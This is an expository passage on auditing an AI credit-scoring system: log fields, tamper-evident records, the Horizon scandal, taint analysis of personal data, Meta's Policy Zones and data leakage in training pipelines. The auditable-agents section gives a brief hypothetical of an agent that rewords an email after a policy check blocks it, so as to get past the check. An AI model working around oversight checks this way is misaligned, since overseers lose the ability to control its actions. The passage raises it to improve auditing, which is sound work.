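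Someone still has to decide which fields a log needs. Driouich and colleagues include the system's identity and version, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* also covers calls to outside AI models, which the lender would need to record if its provider bought part of the scoring from another company. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026) warns that log statements can expose sensitive information, so recording everything is not a safe alternative to choosing fields.

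The applicant may need these fields before the logging duty applies. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the logging duty for uses such as credit scoring. Explaining an agent's decision can require unusual fields. To estimate how much one step mattered, Mahale reruns the agent with that step changed and the same random numbers in later steps, so the log has to contain those numbers. Even with those numbers, the step identified depends on what the method looks for. In a simulated four-step decision, one method looked for the step that made the outcome inevitable and another for the step that contributed most to it. They picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs.

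A field can also be present but wrong. *LogUpdater* (2024) gives an example from the database Cassandra, in which a log message labeled as showing the left branch of a data structure prints the right one. Such mistakes don't affect what the program does, so ordinary tests miss them. In the lender's system, a programmer might fill the officer field with the account that runs the program, so every entry names the same "officer". Data-flow analysis can detect this by tracing the logged value back to its source and checking whether it comes from the officer's login.

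Even a correct name doesn't show that the officer was allowed to decide. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can establish valid authority only if it shows that someone had granted the authority, that it covered the action and that nobody had revoked it by then. Similarly, an entry for a completed action doesn't show whether a person had the power and the time to stop it. Janssen supports this by argument and has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases from different kinds of record, but reports no results yet.

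### Auditable agents

Nian and colleagues' proposition is part of a framework for auditing AI agents after deployment. It has five dimensions:

- Action recoverability: whether the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- Lifecycle coverage: whether it includes their context, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.
- Policy checkability: whether someone can determine from the record if the system followed a given rule.
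- Responsibility attribution: whether an auditor can trace an action back through the tools and agents involved to whoever started it.
- Evidence integrity: whether the record has protection against undetected changes.

A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewords the email and gets approval. If the log records only the final email, an auditor can recover the action but not its context, and can't tell whether the agent was working around the check.

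The framework groups mechanisms by when they operate. Detection is static analysis of code and configuration before deployment. Enforcement intercepts each action at run time, checks it against the rules and records the result. Recovery reconstructs events afterwards from whatever evidence survives. Nian and colleagues rate detection as only partial support for all five dimensions. A static tool can find that the function that sends emails has no logging, but it can't examine an actual run or its record. They rate enforcement as direct support for every dimension except responsibility attribution, because it usually captures the component that acted but not the whole chain behind it. The detection rating seems a little low in one respect, since by their own proposition a field missing from all the logging code is conclusive, not just a warning sign.

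Their evidence on detection is less direct. They used results from Agent Audit, the scanner for Python agents, which reported 617 findings in six prominent open-source projects. Of these, 269 were critical, and 64% of the total concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers treat these security findings as a proxy for poor auditability, reasoning that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The connection is loose, because a program can have a dangerous tool and still log every call to it, or be secure and log nothing.

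The count of 617 findings also calls for caution, because only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, and automated triage dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Nian and colleagues list predicting auditability gaps directly from logging code as an open problem.

For enforcement, they report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. It checks each call, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the second or more that a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. For a system such as the lender's, this delay is therefore a weak reason not to record every action.

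Recovery is harder. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, though other methods did so at most 4% of the time. The method can't restore a missing approval or repair an altered log, and it wouldn't identify the lender's officer, who generates no text. The researchers developed all the tools in these tests themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of any system.

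### Settings that decide what the log keeps

If an analyser finds a logging call on every route, it has shown that the program makes the call, but not that anything stores the entry. Most logging libraries grade entries by severity, such as "debug", "info", "warning" or "error", and discard those below a chosen level. If the lender's program logs decisions as "info" and the level is "warning", which is the default in Python's standard logging library, the library discards the entries without an error message.

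Companies usually keep such choices outside the program so they can change them without releasing new code. Programmers want detailed logs during testing but fewer entries in live use, where storage costs money. A company may also save storage by sampling, which keeps only a fraction of the entries. The retention period and access rights are usually set in the log store, a separate service that may hold records from many programs. The lender decides which of its staff can use the store, and the provider can't know their names when it writes the code.

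Some of these settings are in configuration files that a tool can read, as *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, notes. Suppose the lender has this one:

```
log_level: warning
sample_rate: 0.1
retention_days: 30
can_delete: [administrators, support]
```

A tool could flag every line. The first line discards the "info" entries, which the tool can discover only by reading the code and the file together, because neither is wrong alone. Even if somebody corrects the level, the second line keeps only one entry in ten, or about 30 of the 300 decisions made each day. That may be enough to measure response times, but not to investigate a particular applicant's complaint. The third line keeps entries for far less than the legal minimum of six months, and the fourth lets two groups of people delete evidence.

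Such a file shows what somebody intended, and the live settings may differ. An administrator may have changed the retention period in the log store's control panel, or a start-up command may override the log level. If a line is missing, the system uses a default that the tool has to account for. The file also doesn't show how many people are in the "support" group or whether the store ran out of space in May. The lender can check retention more directly by trying to retrieve an entry from five months ago.

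### Who can change the record

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for a log. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, the log accepts new entries but does not allow deletions or reordering. At the third, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it. At the fourth, the system also signs entries or batches of them, and an outsider can verify the signatures without relying on that system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working Python prototype of a tamper-evident log and reports that developers can add it to existing systems with modest effort.

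An analyser can confirm that the lender's program hashes and signs each log entry and contains no code that deletes any. But an administrator with direct access to the log store can change or delete entries without using the program. If they can also use the signing key, they can hide a change by recalculating the hashes and signatures from that entry onward. Signing an old log doesn't help much either, because the signature can't show whether somebody altered the log before it was signed.

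The British Post Office scandal shows how much can depend on these protections, although the system involved, Horizon, was not an AI system. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 2000. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 2000 and 2015, courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters of crimes such as theft and fraud on evidence from Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and that's what they became*.

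Subpostmasters sued, and the High Court ruled on the system's reliability in December 2019. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that staff at Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that these inserted transactions would look as though the subpostmaster had made them. The log's most important field, the identity of the person responsible, was therefore misleading.

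A separate log should have shown what these powerful users did, but it did not exist before 2009. Until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off, which Fraser called "a plainly inadequate record". The experts on both sides agreed that even the later log was not useful evidence of remote access. They could establish that staff had used one powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but could not reliably determine how often anyone had changed branch data. According to a document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), there was also no historic record of everyone who had held such access.

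Subpostmasters also had no independent way to check. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Fujitsu, whose software or staff might have caused a shortfall, controlled the fuller audit data, which was the best evidence about the shortfall and included the only record of which keys someone had pressed in a branch. The Post Office had to request this data from Fujitsu, which had a system of charges for such requests.

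An analyst with Horizon's source code could in principle have found that the user log lacked a field for actions. The code would not have shown that every member of a large support team held a role that, according to Fujitsu's own documents, they were not supposed to have. Finding that required the access lists, and the auditors Ernst & Young had reported weaknesses in these access controls by 2011. The lender would be in a position like the Post Office's if only the software company could retrieve the scoring logs. The lender could insist on its own copy of every entry, in a store that the company's staff can't change, and give applicants or their experts access in a dispute. Static analysis can confirm that the program sends the copy, but the lender has to check the store's permissions to know who can alter it.

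## Tracing personal data through the code

The lender's program copies an applicant's personal data each time it logs an entry about her, and makes further copies as it scores applications, drafts letters and measures website traffic. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for every use of such data and restricts its reuse for new purposes. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the purpose for which personal data used in training was originally collected. Judging whether a use is allowed requires knowing about it, and taint analysis can help by tracing where the code sends the data.

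### Following a health note

Suppose the application form has a box for explaining gaps in income, and an applicant writes that she spent four months in hospital. The GDPR gives health data special protection, so the lender wants to know whether her note reaches the scoring model or an outside company that analyses website traffic. The tool's user lists `form.health_note` as a source, and `model.predict` and `analytics.send` as sinks.

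```
 1  form = receive_form()
 2  note = form.health_note
 3  text = tidy(note)
 4  details = [form.income, form.debts]
 5  score = model.predict(details)
 6  event = {"page": "apply", "comment": text}
 7  analytics.send(event)

 8  def tidy(words):
 9      return words.strip()
```

The tool works through the program as follows:

- Line 2 copies the source into `note`, so the tool marks `note`.
- Line 3 passes `note` to the function `tidy`, which removes spaces from both ends. The tool carries the mark into the function and back out with the result, so `text` is now marked too.
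- Line 4 uses only the income and debts. `details` stays unmarked, and the tool reports nothing at line 5.
- Line 6 puts `text` into `event`, which receives the mark.
- Line 7 passes `event` to a sink, so the tool reports the path 2 → 3 → 8 → 9 → 6 → 7.

This finding is correct because the analytics company receives the note. A text search for `health_note` would have found only line 2. If the user had listed `tidy` as a function that makes data safe, the tool would have dropped the mark at line 3 without checking whether `tidy` removes the health details.

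Now suppose that the programmer had put two fields in one list:

```
row = [form.income, form.health_note]
score = model.predict(row[0])
```

The model receives only the income. But some tools keep a single mark for a whole list, so they would report that the health note reaches the model. Luo, Pauck and colleagues use almost the same pattern in *TaintBench* to illustrate a false alarm.

A tool can also miss a real flow if the data passes through a database. Here the web program saves the note, and a separate program loads it overnight:

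```
database.save(form.id, form.health_note)

record = database.load(application_id)
score = model.predict(record)
```

The note reaches the model, but no variable connects the two programs, so the trace ends at `save`. The user could list `database.load` as another source, but the tool would then mark everything loaded from the database, including incomes, unless it tracks each column separately. The trace also misses fields whose names are set outside the code. The expression `getattr(form, settings["extra_field"])` fetches whichever field is named in a settings file, and if that is the health note, its name doesn't appear in the code.

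### Accuracy on test programs and real apps

Many of the published accuracy figures come from Android apps. The taint analyser in *FlowDroid* (Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, 2014) found 93% of the leaks in DroidBench, a set of small test apps, and 86% of its reports were correct. The same team built the analyser and the test apps.

Real apps are harder to use as a test because usually nobody has a full list of their flows, as *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* (2018) points out. Luo and colleagues addressed this by documenting flows in 39 real malware apps. They found 149 by hand and added 54 after checking what the analysers reported. Their measuring software could distinguish 186 of these 203 flows. They then tested FlowDroid on both collections with different lists of sources and sinks.

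| List given to FlowDroid | Flows found in DroidBench 3.0 | Flows found in real malware |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid's default list | 89 of 163 (55%) | 26 of 186 (14%) |
| A list drawn from the known flows in the collection | 96 of 163 (59%) | 84 of 186 (45%) |
| A separate list for each app | Not tested | 102 of 186 (55%) |

The right list tripled the number of flows found in real apps, but the researchers could write it only because they already knew the flows. The lender would have to write its own list without knowing them. Even the 55% somewhat overstates the analysers' performance, because some of the flows had been found with their help.

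A longer list of sources and sinks can make an analyser find fewer flows. FlowDroid found 18 more when the researchers removed sources and sinks irrelevant to each app. In one case they traced, a newer version of the tool seemed to stop following a mark at the first sink it reached, so it missed a second one further along. If the lender's program wrote the health note to a log file and then sent it to the analytics company, adding the log file to the list could hide the more serious leak. With the collection's list, the newer version, from 2019, found only 41 flows, about half as many as the 2017 version. A company can therefore lose findings by updating its analyser, even if its own code hasn't changed.

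Luo and colleagues also altered the apps so that the known flows no longer occurred. FlowDroid still reported about half of the flows it had found before. A programmer who fixed a leak by overwriting the note might therefore keep getting the same alarm.

Unlike the lender's system, these apps are phone malware, but they are probably a better guide than DroidBench because their data flows are more complex. Of the 203 flows, 175 combined several difficult features, such as lists, callbacks and messages between parts of an app, whereas DroidBench mostly tests one feature at a time.

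### Language models as tracers

A language model can suggest sources and sinks that nobody has listed. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes AdaTaint, in which a model proposes them from a project's functions, change history and documentation, and a conventional analysis then checks the proposals against the program. *AndroByte* (2025) uses no list of sinks. Its model summarises what each piece of code does and identifies sinks from the context. The conventional tools it was compared with needed a list of 82 sinks.

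Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, had a language model trace data flows itself. The model explored each app with tools that fetch functions and show where the program uses them. They repeated every analysis three or five times and kept only the flows that appeared in most runs. On DroidBench, Gemini 3 Flash achieved an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.55 for FlowDroid with its default settings.

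The difference was especially large for implicit flows, which reveal information without copying it. In the lender's program, this code would be an example:

```
flag = 0
if note != "":
    flag = 1
model.predict([form.income, flag])
```

The model receives none of the applicant's words, but the flag reveals that she wrote a note. On implicit flows like this one, FlowDroid scored zero and Gemini scored 0.94. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored only 0.22, so the result depends heavily on which model does the analysis.

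DroidBench has been public for years, with the answers in its source code comments, so Gemini's training data may have included them. The researchers' test on five real apps is therefore more informative, though very small. Gemini reported 17 flows that FlowDroid did not, even after the researchers gave FlowDroid the same sources and sinks. Two reviewers confirmed 16 of them, and the other was a hallucination. Gemini also missed several flows that FlowDroid found, and the majority rule discarded some real ones. A lender could therefore use a model to find additional leaks, but not to show that there are none.

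### Checking code against the GDPR

Some researchers have tried to match code directly to the legal provisions it may breach. Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *GDPR-Bench-Android*, collected 1,951 violations from 15 open-source projects, each labelled with the GDPR article the code appeared to breach. They tested eight language models, a rule-based analyser, a model that could retrieve similar examples and an agent that could search the code and look up articles.

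| Task | Best method | Best result | Rule-based analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a violated article on the first guess, given a whole file | Agent | 17.4% | 9.8% |
| Name a violated article on the first guess, given the relevant lines | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.6% | 1.9% |
| List every violated article for a short piece of code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | F1 of 0.058 | F1 of 0.010 |

The 61.6% applies only after somebody has located the offending lines. A company checking its own system starts with whole files, where even the best method was wrong more than four times out of five. The test data also came from known violations, so the scores don't show how often a method would flag lawful code as a violation. More than half of the violations were in a single tool for spying on phones. Ran and colleagues chose such projects because their violations are clear-cut, and a lender's mistakes would probably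 be subtler.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One sample marks a line that opens the phone's camera as a violation of Article 32 because the processing isn't documented. But Article 32 covers security. The duty to keep records of processing is in Article 30, and a company would normally keep those records outside the program. A related benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025), tested six models on Brazilian, Singaporean and Canadian privacy law, with uneven results across tasks and countries.

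### Meta's memo and Policy Zones

In a large company, it can be hard to find out where data goes. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022), in *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*, reported on a leaked internal document from 2021 in which Facebook engineers working on advertising and business products described systems with "open borders". The engineers wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". According to the Washington Examiner's *Leaked memo*, they therefore couldn't confidently promise outsiders that the company would not use certain data for a certain purpose. The IAPP reported that a Facebook spokesperson replied that it was "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the document that the company could not comply with privacy law.

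Meta, Facebook's parent company, later reported that its engineers had relied on checks at individual points to control data use, such as `if` statements in code and lists of who could open a dataset (Meta, 2024). These checks needed repeated audits as the code changed, and they did not scale to requirements that crossed dozens of systems. The engineers then used static code analysis, logs and records of database queries to map which datasets feed which others. The map showed where data went, but people still had to audit many individual datasets.

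Meta's next step was Policy Zones, part of a wider programme called Privacy Aware Infrastructure. Engineers attach a label to a dataset, such as `MESSAGING_DATA`, and define the purposes for which programs may use it. When a program reads labelled data, Policy Zones tracks the label at runtime and checks each transfer. An engineer can respond to a violation by labelling the destination, blocking the transfer, or recording that no labelled data passes through. At first the system only logs violations. Once engineers have dealt with them, it blocks any new ones.

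Static analysis thus helps engineers find the flows, and runtime tracking enforces the rules. Together they can catch the flows that the analyser missed in the lender's program, because a label on a database column remains when the overnight program loads the note, and the field that `getattr` fetches is known at runtime.

Meta (2025) describes the version for its data warehouse, where most processing uses SQL, a language for database queries. A parser extracts the inputs and outputs of each query, and a service checks whether the labels permit the transfer. Meta reports that the system analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and performs trillions of consent checks an hour. The system also covers AI training. If a team trains a spam filter on message delivery times, the training job and the finished model both take on the label of that data.

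The approach depends partly on restricting the language. SQL makes inputs and outputs relatively easy to extract, but some jobs in the warehouse run general-purpose code that the parser can't analyse. Meta has built separate checks for some of these jobs and still keeps data physically apart where it can't track the flow. Integrating the system took years, and meeting a single complex requirement may involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Meta's posts show that it runs such checks on a very large scale, but they give no rate of missed flows or wrong labels, and the company is describing its own system.

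### What a traced flow leaves open

Even a complete and correct map of where the health note goes would not by itself show whether the lender had violated the GDPR. Ran and colleagues point out that the legality of a flow depends on circumstances such as consent. An analyser can check that the program sends the note only if `consent_given` is true, using the same search as for approval gates. It can also detect whether the form ticks the consent box in advance, since a pre-ticked box does not count as consent under the GDPR. The code doesn't show whether the applicant understood the request, or whether a member of staff told her on the phone that she had to agree to get the loan.

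The purpose can change while the flow stays the same. The lender might send notes to the analytics company to find out why people abandon the form, and later use the results to target advertisements. Pixel Envy's *Facebook Does Not Know What It Does With Users’ Data*, a blog commentary on the leaked document, describes how Facebook took phone numbers that people had provided to secure their accounts and used them for contact suggestions and advertising. A trace could have shown the numbers reaching the advertising system, but somebody would still have needed to know why Facebook had asked for them and whether the law allowed the new use.

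If the applicant asks the lender to erase her note, an analyser can check that the program deletes it from every table the code copies it to. But the database service may also make a nightly backup, which the lender's program never touches. The backup settings determine how long the note survives there, and restoring an old backup could bring it back. To test this, the lender could delete an invented applicant's note, wait until the backups should have expired, and then search the remaining copies for it.

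The trace also ends at the sink, `analytics.send`, which passes the note to another company. That company may delete the note within an hour, keep it for years or sell it, and the lender's code would be the same in each case. The lender needs a contract that limits what the recipient may do and a way to check compliance, such as an audit.

### Purpose and consent as labels

A toolmaker could reply that purposes and consent can be part of the analysis too, if developers write them down as labels. Policy Zones already works this way, and the lender could do the same on a small scale:

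```
health_note       may be used for: manual_review
analytics.send    purpose: site_statistics
```

A tool can now report that the program uses the note for a purpose its label doesn't permit, which is an improvement over a list of flows. But if a programmer changes the second label to `manual_review`, the warning disappears, although the program still sends the same note to the same company. The tool verifies that the flows are consistent with the labels, but it can't determine from the labels whether they are true.

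The same problem affects the other labels. Applicants may describe an illness in a box called `other_comments`, which has no health label. If a programmer moves customers to a new database and sets `consent_given` to true by default, every later consent check would pass, even for customers who never consented.

Labels can also spread too far. If any use of labelled data passes the label on, a daily count of applications could receive a health label just because the query read the same table. Meta calls this "label creep" and allows engineers to remove labels through a controlled process, which can include review by human experts. Each removal is a judgement that the result is no longer sensitive, and a mistake leaves the data unprotected from then on. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists managing these removals and translating privacy restrictions into code among the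 system's challenges.

Labels are still useful because they reduce how much people must review. If the lender has 400 flows of personal data but only 12 labels and three approved removals, a privacy officer can review those 15 decisions and use the tool to check the flows against them. Meta also restricts who can create, attach or remove a label, and uses automated classifiers to help identify data that needs one. The lender could read a sample of the comments to look for unlabelled health details, ask each team what it does with the data, and compare recorded consents with the forms applicants completed.

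## Whether the data used is fit for the purpose

A provider could account for every flow of personal data and still train its model on unsuitable records. Article 10 requires data sets that suit the system's purpose. For the lender's scoring model, the data is mostly a file of past loans. The source code contains instructions for processing this file but not the file itself.

### Where the evidence lies

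| Requirement | What the code can show | Where the main evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and collection | Which file or service the program reads | Records about the dataset, such as supply contracts |
| Labelling | The rule, if a program assigns the labels | The dataset and the labelling instructions |
| Representativeness | Which records the program filters out | The dataset, compared with knowledge of future applicants |
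| Freedom from errors | Which validity checks run | The dataset, compared with original documents |
| Completeness | What happens to blank fields | The dataset, and knowledge of who is missing from it |
| Bias | Whether a bias test runs, and for which groups | Test results, and knowledge of how people have treated those groups |

The code may reveal that the program reads `loans_2019.csv`, but the provider needs other records to show which bank supplied the data and why the bank originally collected the borrowers' details.

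The label in credit scoring is whether a borrower repaid. If a program assigns it, for example by counting a loan as unpaid after 90 days in arrears, a reviewer can read the rule in the code. If bank staff enter it by hand, the provider has to check it against the loan documents. The Act's quality criteria also cover labels, according to *Recital 67*, an explanatory recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

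Validity checks catch only some errors. A program can reject an income of minus €500, but it will accept an entry of €31,000 for someone who earns €13,000.

Gaps can be harder to notice than errors. A file of past loans leaves out everyone the bank turned down, so it contains no evidence of whether they would have repaid. The file has no blank fields to show this gap, but an analyst who knows how the bank chose its borrowers will expect it.

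To test for bias, the provider must know which applicants belong to which group, but the file may lack data on ethnicity or health. Article 4a allows the use of such data as an exception, under strict conditions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the provider may use it only if no other data would suffice, and must control access to it, delete it afterwards and record why it was strictly necessary.

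### Two files and one script

The provider's training script might load its data like this:

```python
loans = read_file(settings["training_file"])
```

The script gets the file's path from its settings at run time. File A describes 10,000 past borrowers, 200 of them recent immigrants. File B also describes 10,000, but 2,000 of them are recent immigrants. The code is identical in both cases, so any scan of it gives the same result.

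The script also estimates how often the model is wrong. It divides the file into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until it has tested every borrower once. If the model's true error rate for recent immigrants is 10%, the 95% margin on the estimate is approximately:

```
margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

File A:  1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200)   = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points
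File B:  1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points
```

Here `p` is the error rate and `n` is the number of recent immigrants in the test. With file A, the estimate could be anywhere from 5.8% to 14.2%. With file B, it would probably be between 8.7% and 11.3%. If the model is wrong about 7% of other borrowers, an estimate of 10% from file B would show that it treats recent immigrants worse, but the same estimate from file A is too uncertain to show this. The comparison slightly favours file A, because a model with only 200 examples of a group may also make more mistakes about it.

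File B may be less representative than file A. If recent immigrants make up 2% of the lender's applicants, file A matches their share exactly and file B has ten times that share. The formula would also give the same margin if all 2,000 came from one city, because it measures only chance variation. Article 10(3) requires "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups a system is meant for, and the provider may combine data sets to meet this requirement. It could therefore train on file A and use additional records to measure errors for recent immigrants.

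### Detecting data leakage

Code analysis is much more useful for checking how a program handles its data. One serious fault is data leakage, in which test data influences training and makes the model seem more accurate than it is.

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, demonstrate this with random numbers. Their script generates 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers and randomly gives each row one of two labels. There is nothing to learn, so a model should be right about half the time. But the script selects the 25 columns that best match the labels before it separates the test rows from the training rows. With so many columns, some match the labels by chance in both sets of rows, so the model is right 76% of the time.

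Yang and colleagues built a static analyser that follows each dataset through a program. It treats operations on single rows, such as replacing a blank with a fixed value, as harmless. Operations that combine rows, such as calculating an average, can carry information from test rows into training rows. The analyser looks for three faults:

- overlap leakage, where test rows are also in the training data;
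- multi-test leakage, where a developer uses the same test data repeatedly, for example to choose between models, and has no fresh data for a final test;
- preprocessing leakage, where the program prepares training and test rows together, as in the example with random numbers.

The researchers ran the analyser on 107,603 public notebooks from GitHub. Notebooks combine code with its results, and data scientists use them widely. The analyser reported leakage in 29.6% of the notebooks.

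To measure the analyser's accuracy, the researchers labelled 100 notebooks by hand, of which it could process 94. It made three judgements per notebook, and 92.9% of the 282 were right. This figure overstates how well it finds leaks, because only 59 of the 282 were real leaks and a tool that never reported anything would have scored 79%. Of the 41 leaks the analyser reported, 40 were real, but it missed 19 of the 59. Some of the misses involved unsupported libraries or models saved to outside storage. A company should therefore take a warning seriously but not rely much on a clean result.

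The 29.6% figure is probably too low for these notebooks, since the researchers found leakage in 40 of the 100 they labelled. But many public notebooks are coursework or experiments, so the rate for commercial credit-scoring systems could be quite different.

Some leaks do little harm. Roth (2026) reports in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* that, across 2,047 datasets, repeatedly consulting the test data inflated a model's AUC by about 0.040. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Putting columns on a common scale before separating the test rows had almost no effect, although it counts as preprocessing leakage. Using test labels to select columns, as in the random-number example, is one of the serious leaks.

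Developers can now get such warnings while they write code. *LeakageDetector* (2025) packages the analysis by Yang and colleagues as an add-on for PyCharm, a Python editor. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) brings it to notebooks in VS Code and suggests corrections. Roth also cites an analyser by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban that uses abstract interpretation and has a precision of 93%. Users can run the pieces of code in a notebook in any order, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) points out that running them in the wrong order can itself cause leakage.

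AI-written code may need the same checks. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in several data pipelines written by AI agents, which seemed to reproduce mistakes common on the competition site Kaggle. *SemPipes* describes this investigation as superficial.

Roth tries to prevent leakage instead of detecting it afterwards. His library records a hash of each part of the data when it splits training from test rows. It blocks training on test data or unregistered data, and it allows only one final test. A programmer can still alter columns before the split, or start a new session and split the data again. Roth has not yet tested whether people who use the library make fewer mistakes.

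Neither approach can detect a column that reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. The loan file might have a `collections_agent` column, which bank staff fill in only after a borrower stops paying. A model trained on it would predict default almost perfectly in tests, then fail on new applicants, for whom the column is always blank. Yang and colleagues exclude this type of leak because detecting it requires understanding what the data means. Someone who knows the bank's procedures would recognise the problem from the column's name.

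### What a validation step proves

The provider could add a check to the training script:

```python
loans = read_file(settings["training_file"])
if share(loans, "recent_immigrant") < 0.01:
    stop()
train(loans)
```

An analyser can use the same search as for approval gates to prove that training never starts without this check. Both files pass because recent immigrants make up 2% of file A and 20% of file B, but a threshold of 5% would reject file A. The analyser can't determine which threshold is right, and the check relies on a column that may be wrong for many borrowers.

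Article 10 also covers the assumptions behind the data, and code contains some of these. A script that divides by income assumes that nobody's income is zero. *Towards Automatically Inferring Constraints to Identify Implicit Assumptions in Data Analysis* (2026) explores how a tool could infer such assumptions from the code. A reviewer could then check the data file against them.

Some preparation steps look harmless until they run on real data. The script might delete every borrower without five years of address history, which would affect recent immigrants far more than others. A reader can see the deletion in the code, but not whether it removes five or 150 of the 200 recent immigrants in file A. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024) describes mlinspect, a tool that extracts the sequence of steps from Python code and then adds instructions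 to measure how each step changes sensitive groups' share of the data. The tool therefore has to run the program on the data.

### Models from another supplier

If the software company buys a model from a supplier, it may not be able to inspect the training data. For example, if it uses a general-purpose language model to summarise applicants' explanations of gaps in their income, neither the company nor the lender has the text that the supplier used for training.

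Article 53 of the Act gives them two substitutes. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the supplier must give documentation to companies that build on its model, subject to trade secret protection, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the documentation to include, "where applicable", the type and provenance of the data and how the supplier selected and prepared it. Suppliers of open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

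The summary can help answer questions such as which languages the training data covers. But the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) doesn't require the supplier to give the exact mix of sources. For text, the supplier only has to choose one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The supplier has to include demographic details only if they are readily available, relevant and practicable to give. The company could calculate how well file A represents recent immigrants, but it therefore can't do the same for the training data.

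The summaries also vary in quality. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research group's website, lists 80 published summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. It grades the summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Only one summary, which covers two models from the developer Pleias, received an A+ in both categories. The grades do not measure the quality of the training data.

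*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes 43 criteria that a program can check whenever developers build a new version of their system. For bought-in models, the framework checks the supplier's summary instead of demanding documents for each training sample, which the deployer never had, and expects the deployer to document only the parts it controls. This division of work is realistic, but a program that finds the summary complete has not shown that it is true. The European Commission's AI Office can check whether a supplier filled in the summary template correctly, but it doesn't check whether particular works were in the training data. A company that suspects a breach can complain through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

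The software company can still test the model on its own data. It could collect 2,000 explanations written by recent immigrants and have people check the model's summaries of them. This would show how well the model summarises such texts, but not why it makes mistakes. The company would control this test set, so it could also document where the texts came from and who labelled them.

### Documents that change after release

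Some systems also retrieve documents each time they run. The lender's system might look up the current guidance on proof of income before it summarises an application for the officer. If a member of staff replaces the guidance with an outdated version, the next summaries may change even though the code and the model are the same.

The supplier's summary won't help here, because the Commission requires it to cover retrieved data only if the model learns from that data. If the lender controls the documents, they probably count as input data, which Article 26(4) requires the lender to keep relevant and sufficiently representative. An analyser can confirm which folder the program searches, but the lender also needs a record of what was in the folder at the time of each decision.

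### Evidence about the data itself

A cryptographic hash can show which file the provider used. The training script calculates the file's hash when it loads the file and stores the hash with the finished model. An auditor can later calculate the hash of file B, and if the two hashes match, file B is almost certainly the one the script loaded. The script should calculate and store the hash itself, because otherwise someone could train on file A and record the hash of file B. The same method works for retrieved documents if the lender keeps a copy of each version, since nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

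A hash doesn't show the quality of the data, and file A's hash is just as valid as file B's. But nobody can examine the data without knowing the precise version. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most suppliers say they used Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, but not which version. Outsiders therefore can't work out which pages were in the training data.

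Provenance records show where data came from and what happened to it. Many systems keep them only for whole files, so the records would show that a cleaning program turned one loan file into another. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a method that keeps them for individual rows, so the provider could find out which borrowers the cleaning removed and at which step. These records can prove that a row came from a certain bank's file, but not that the bank entered the borrower's income correctly.

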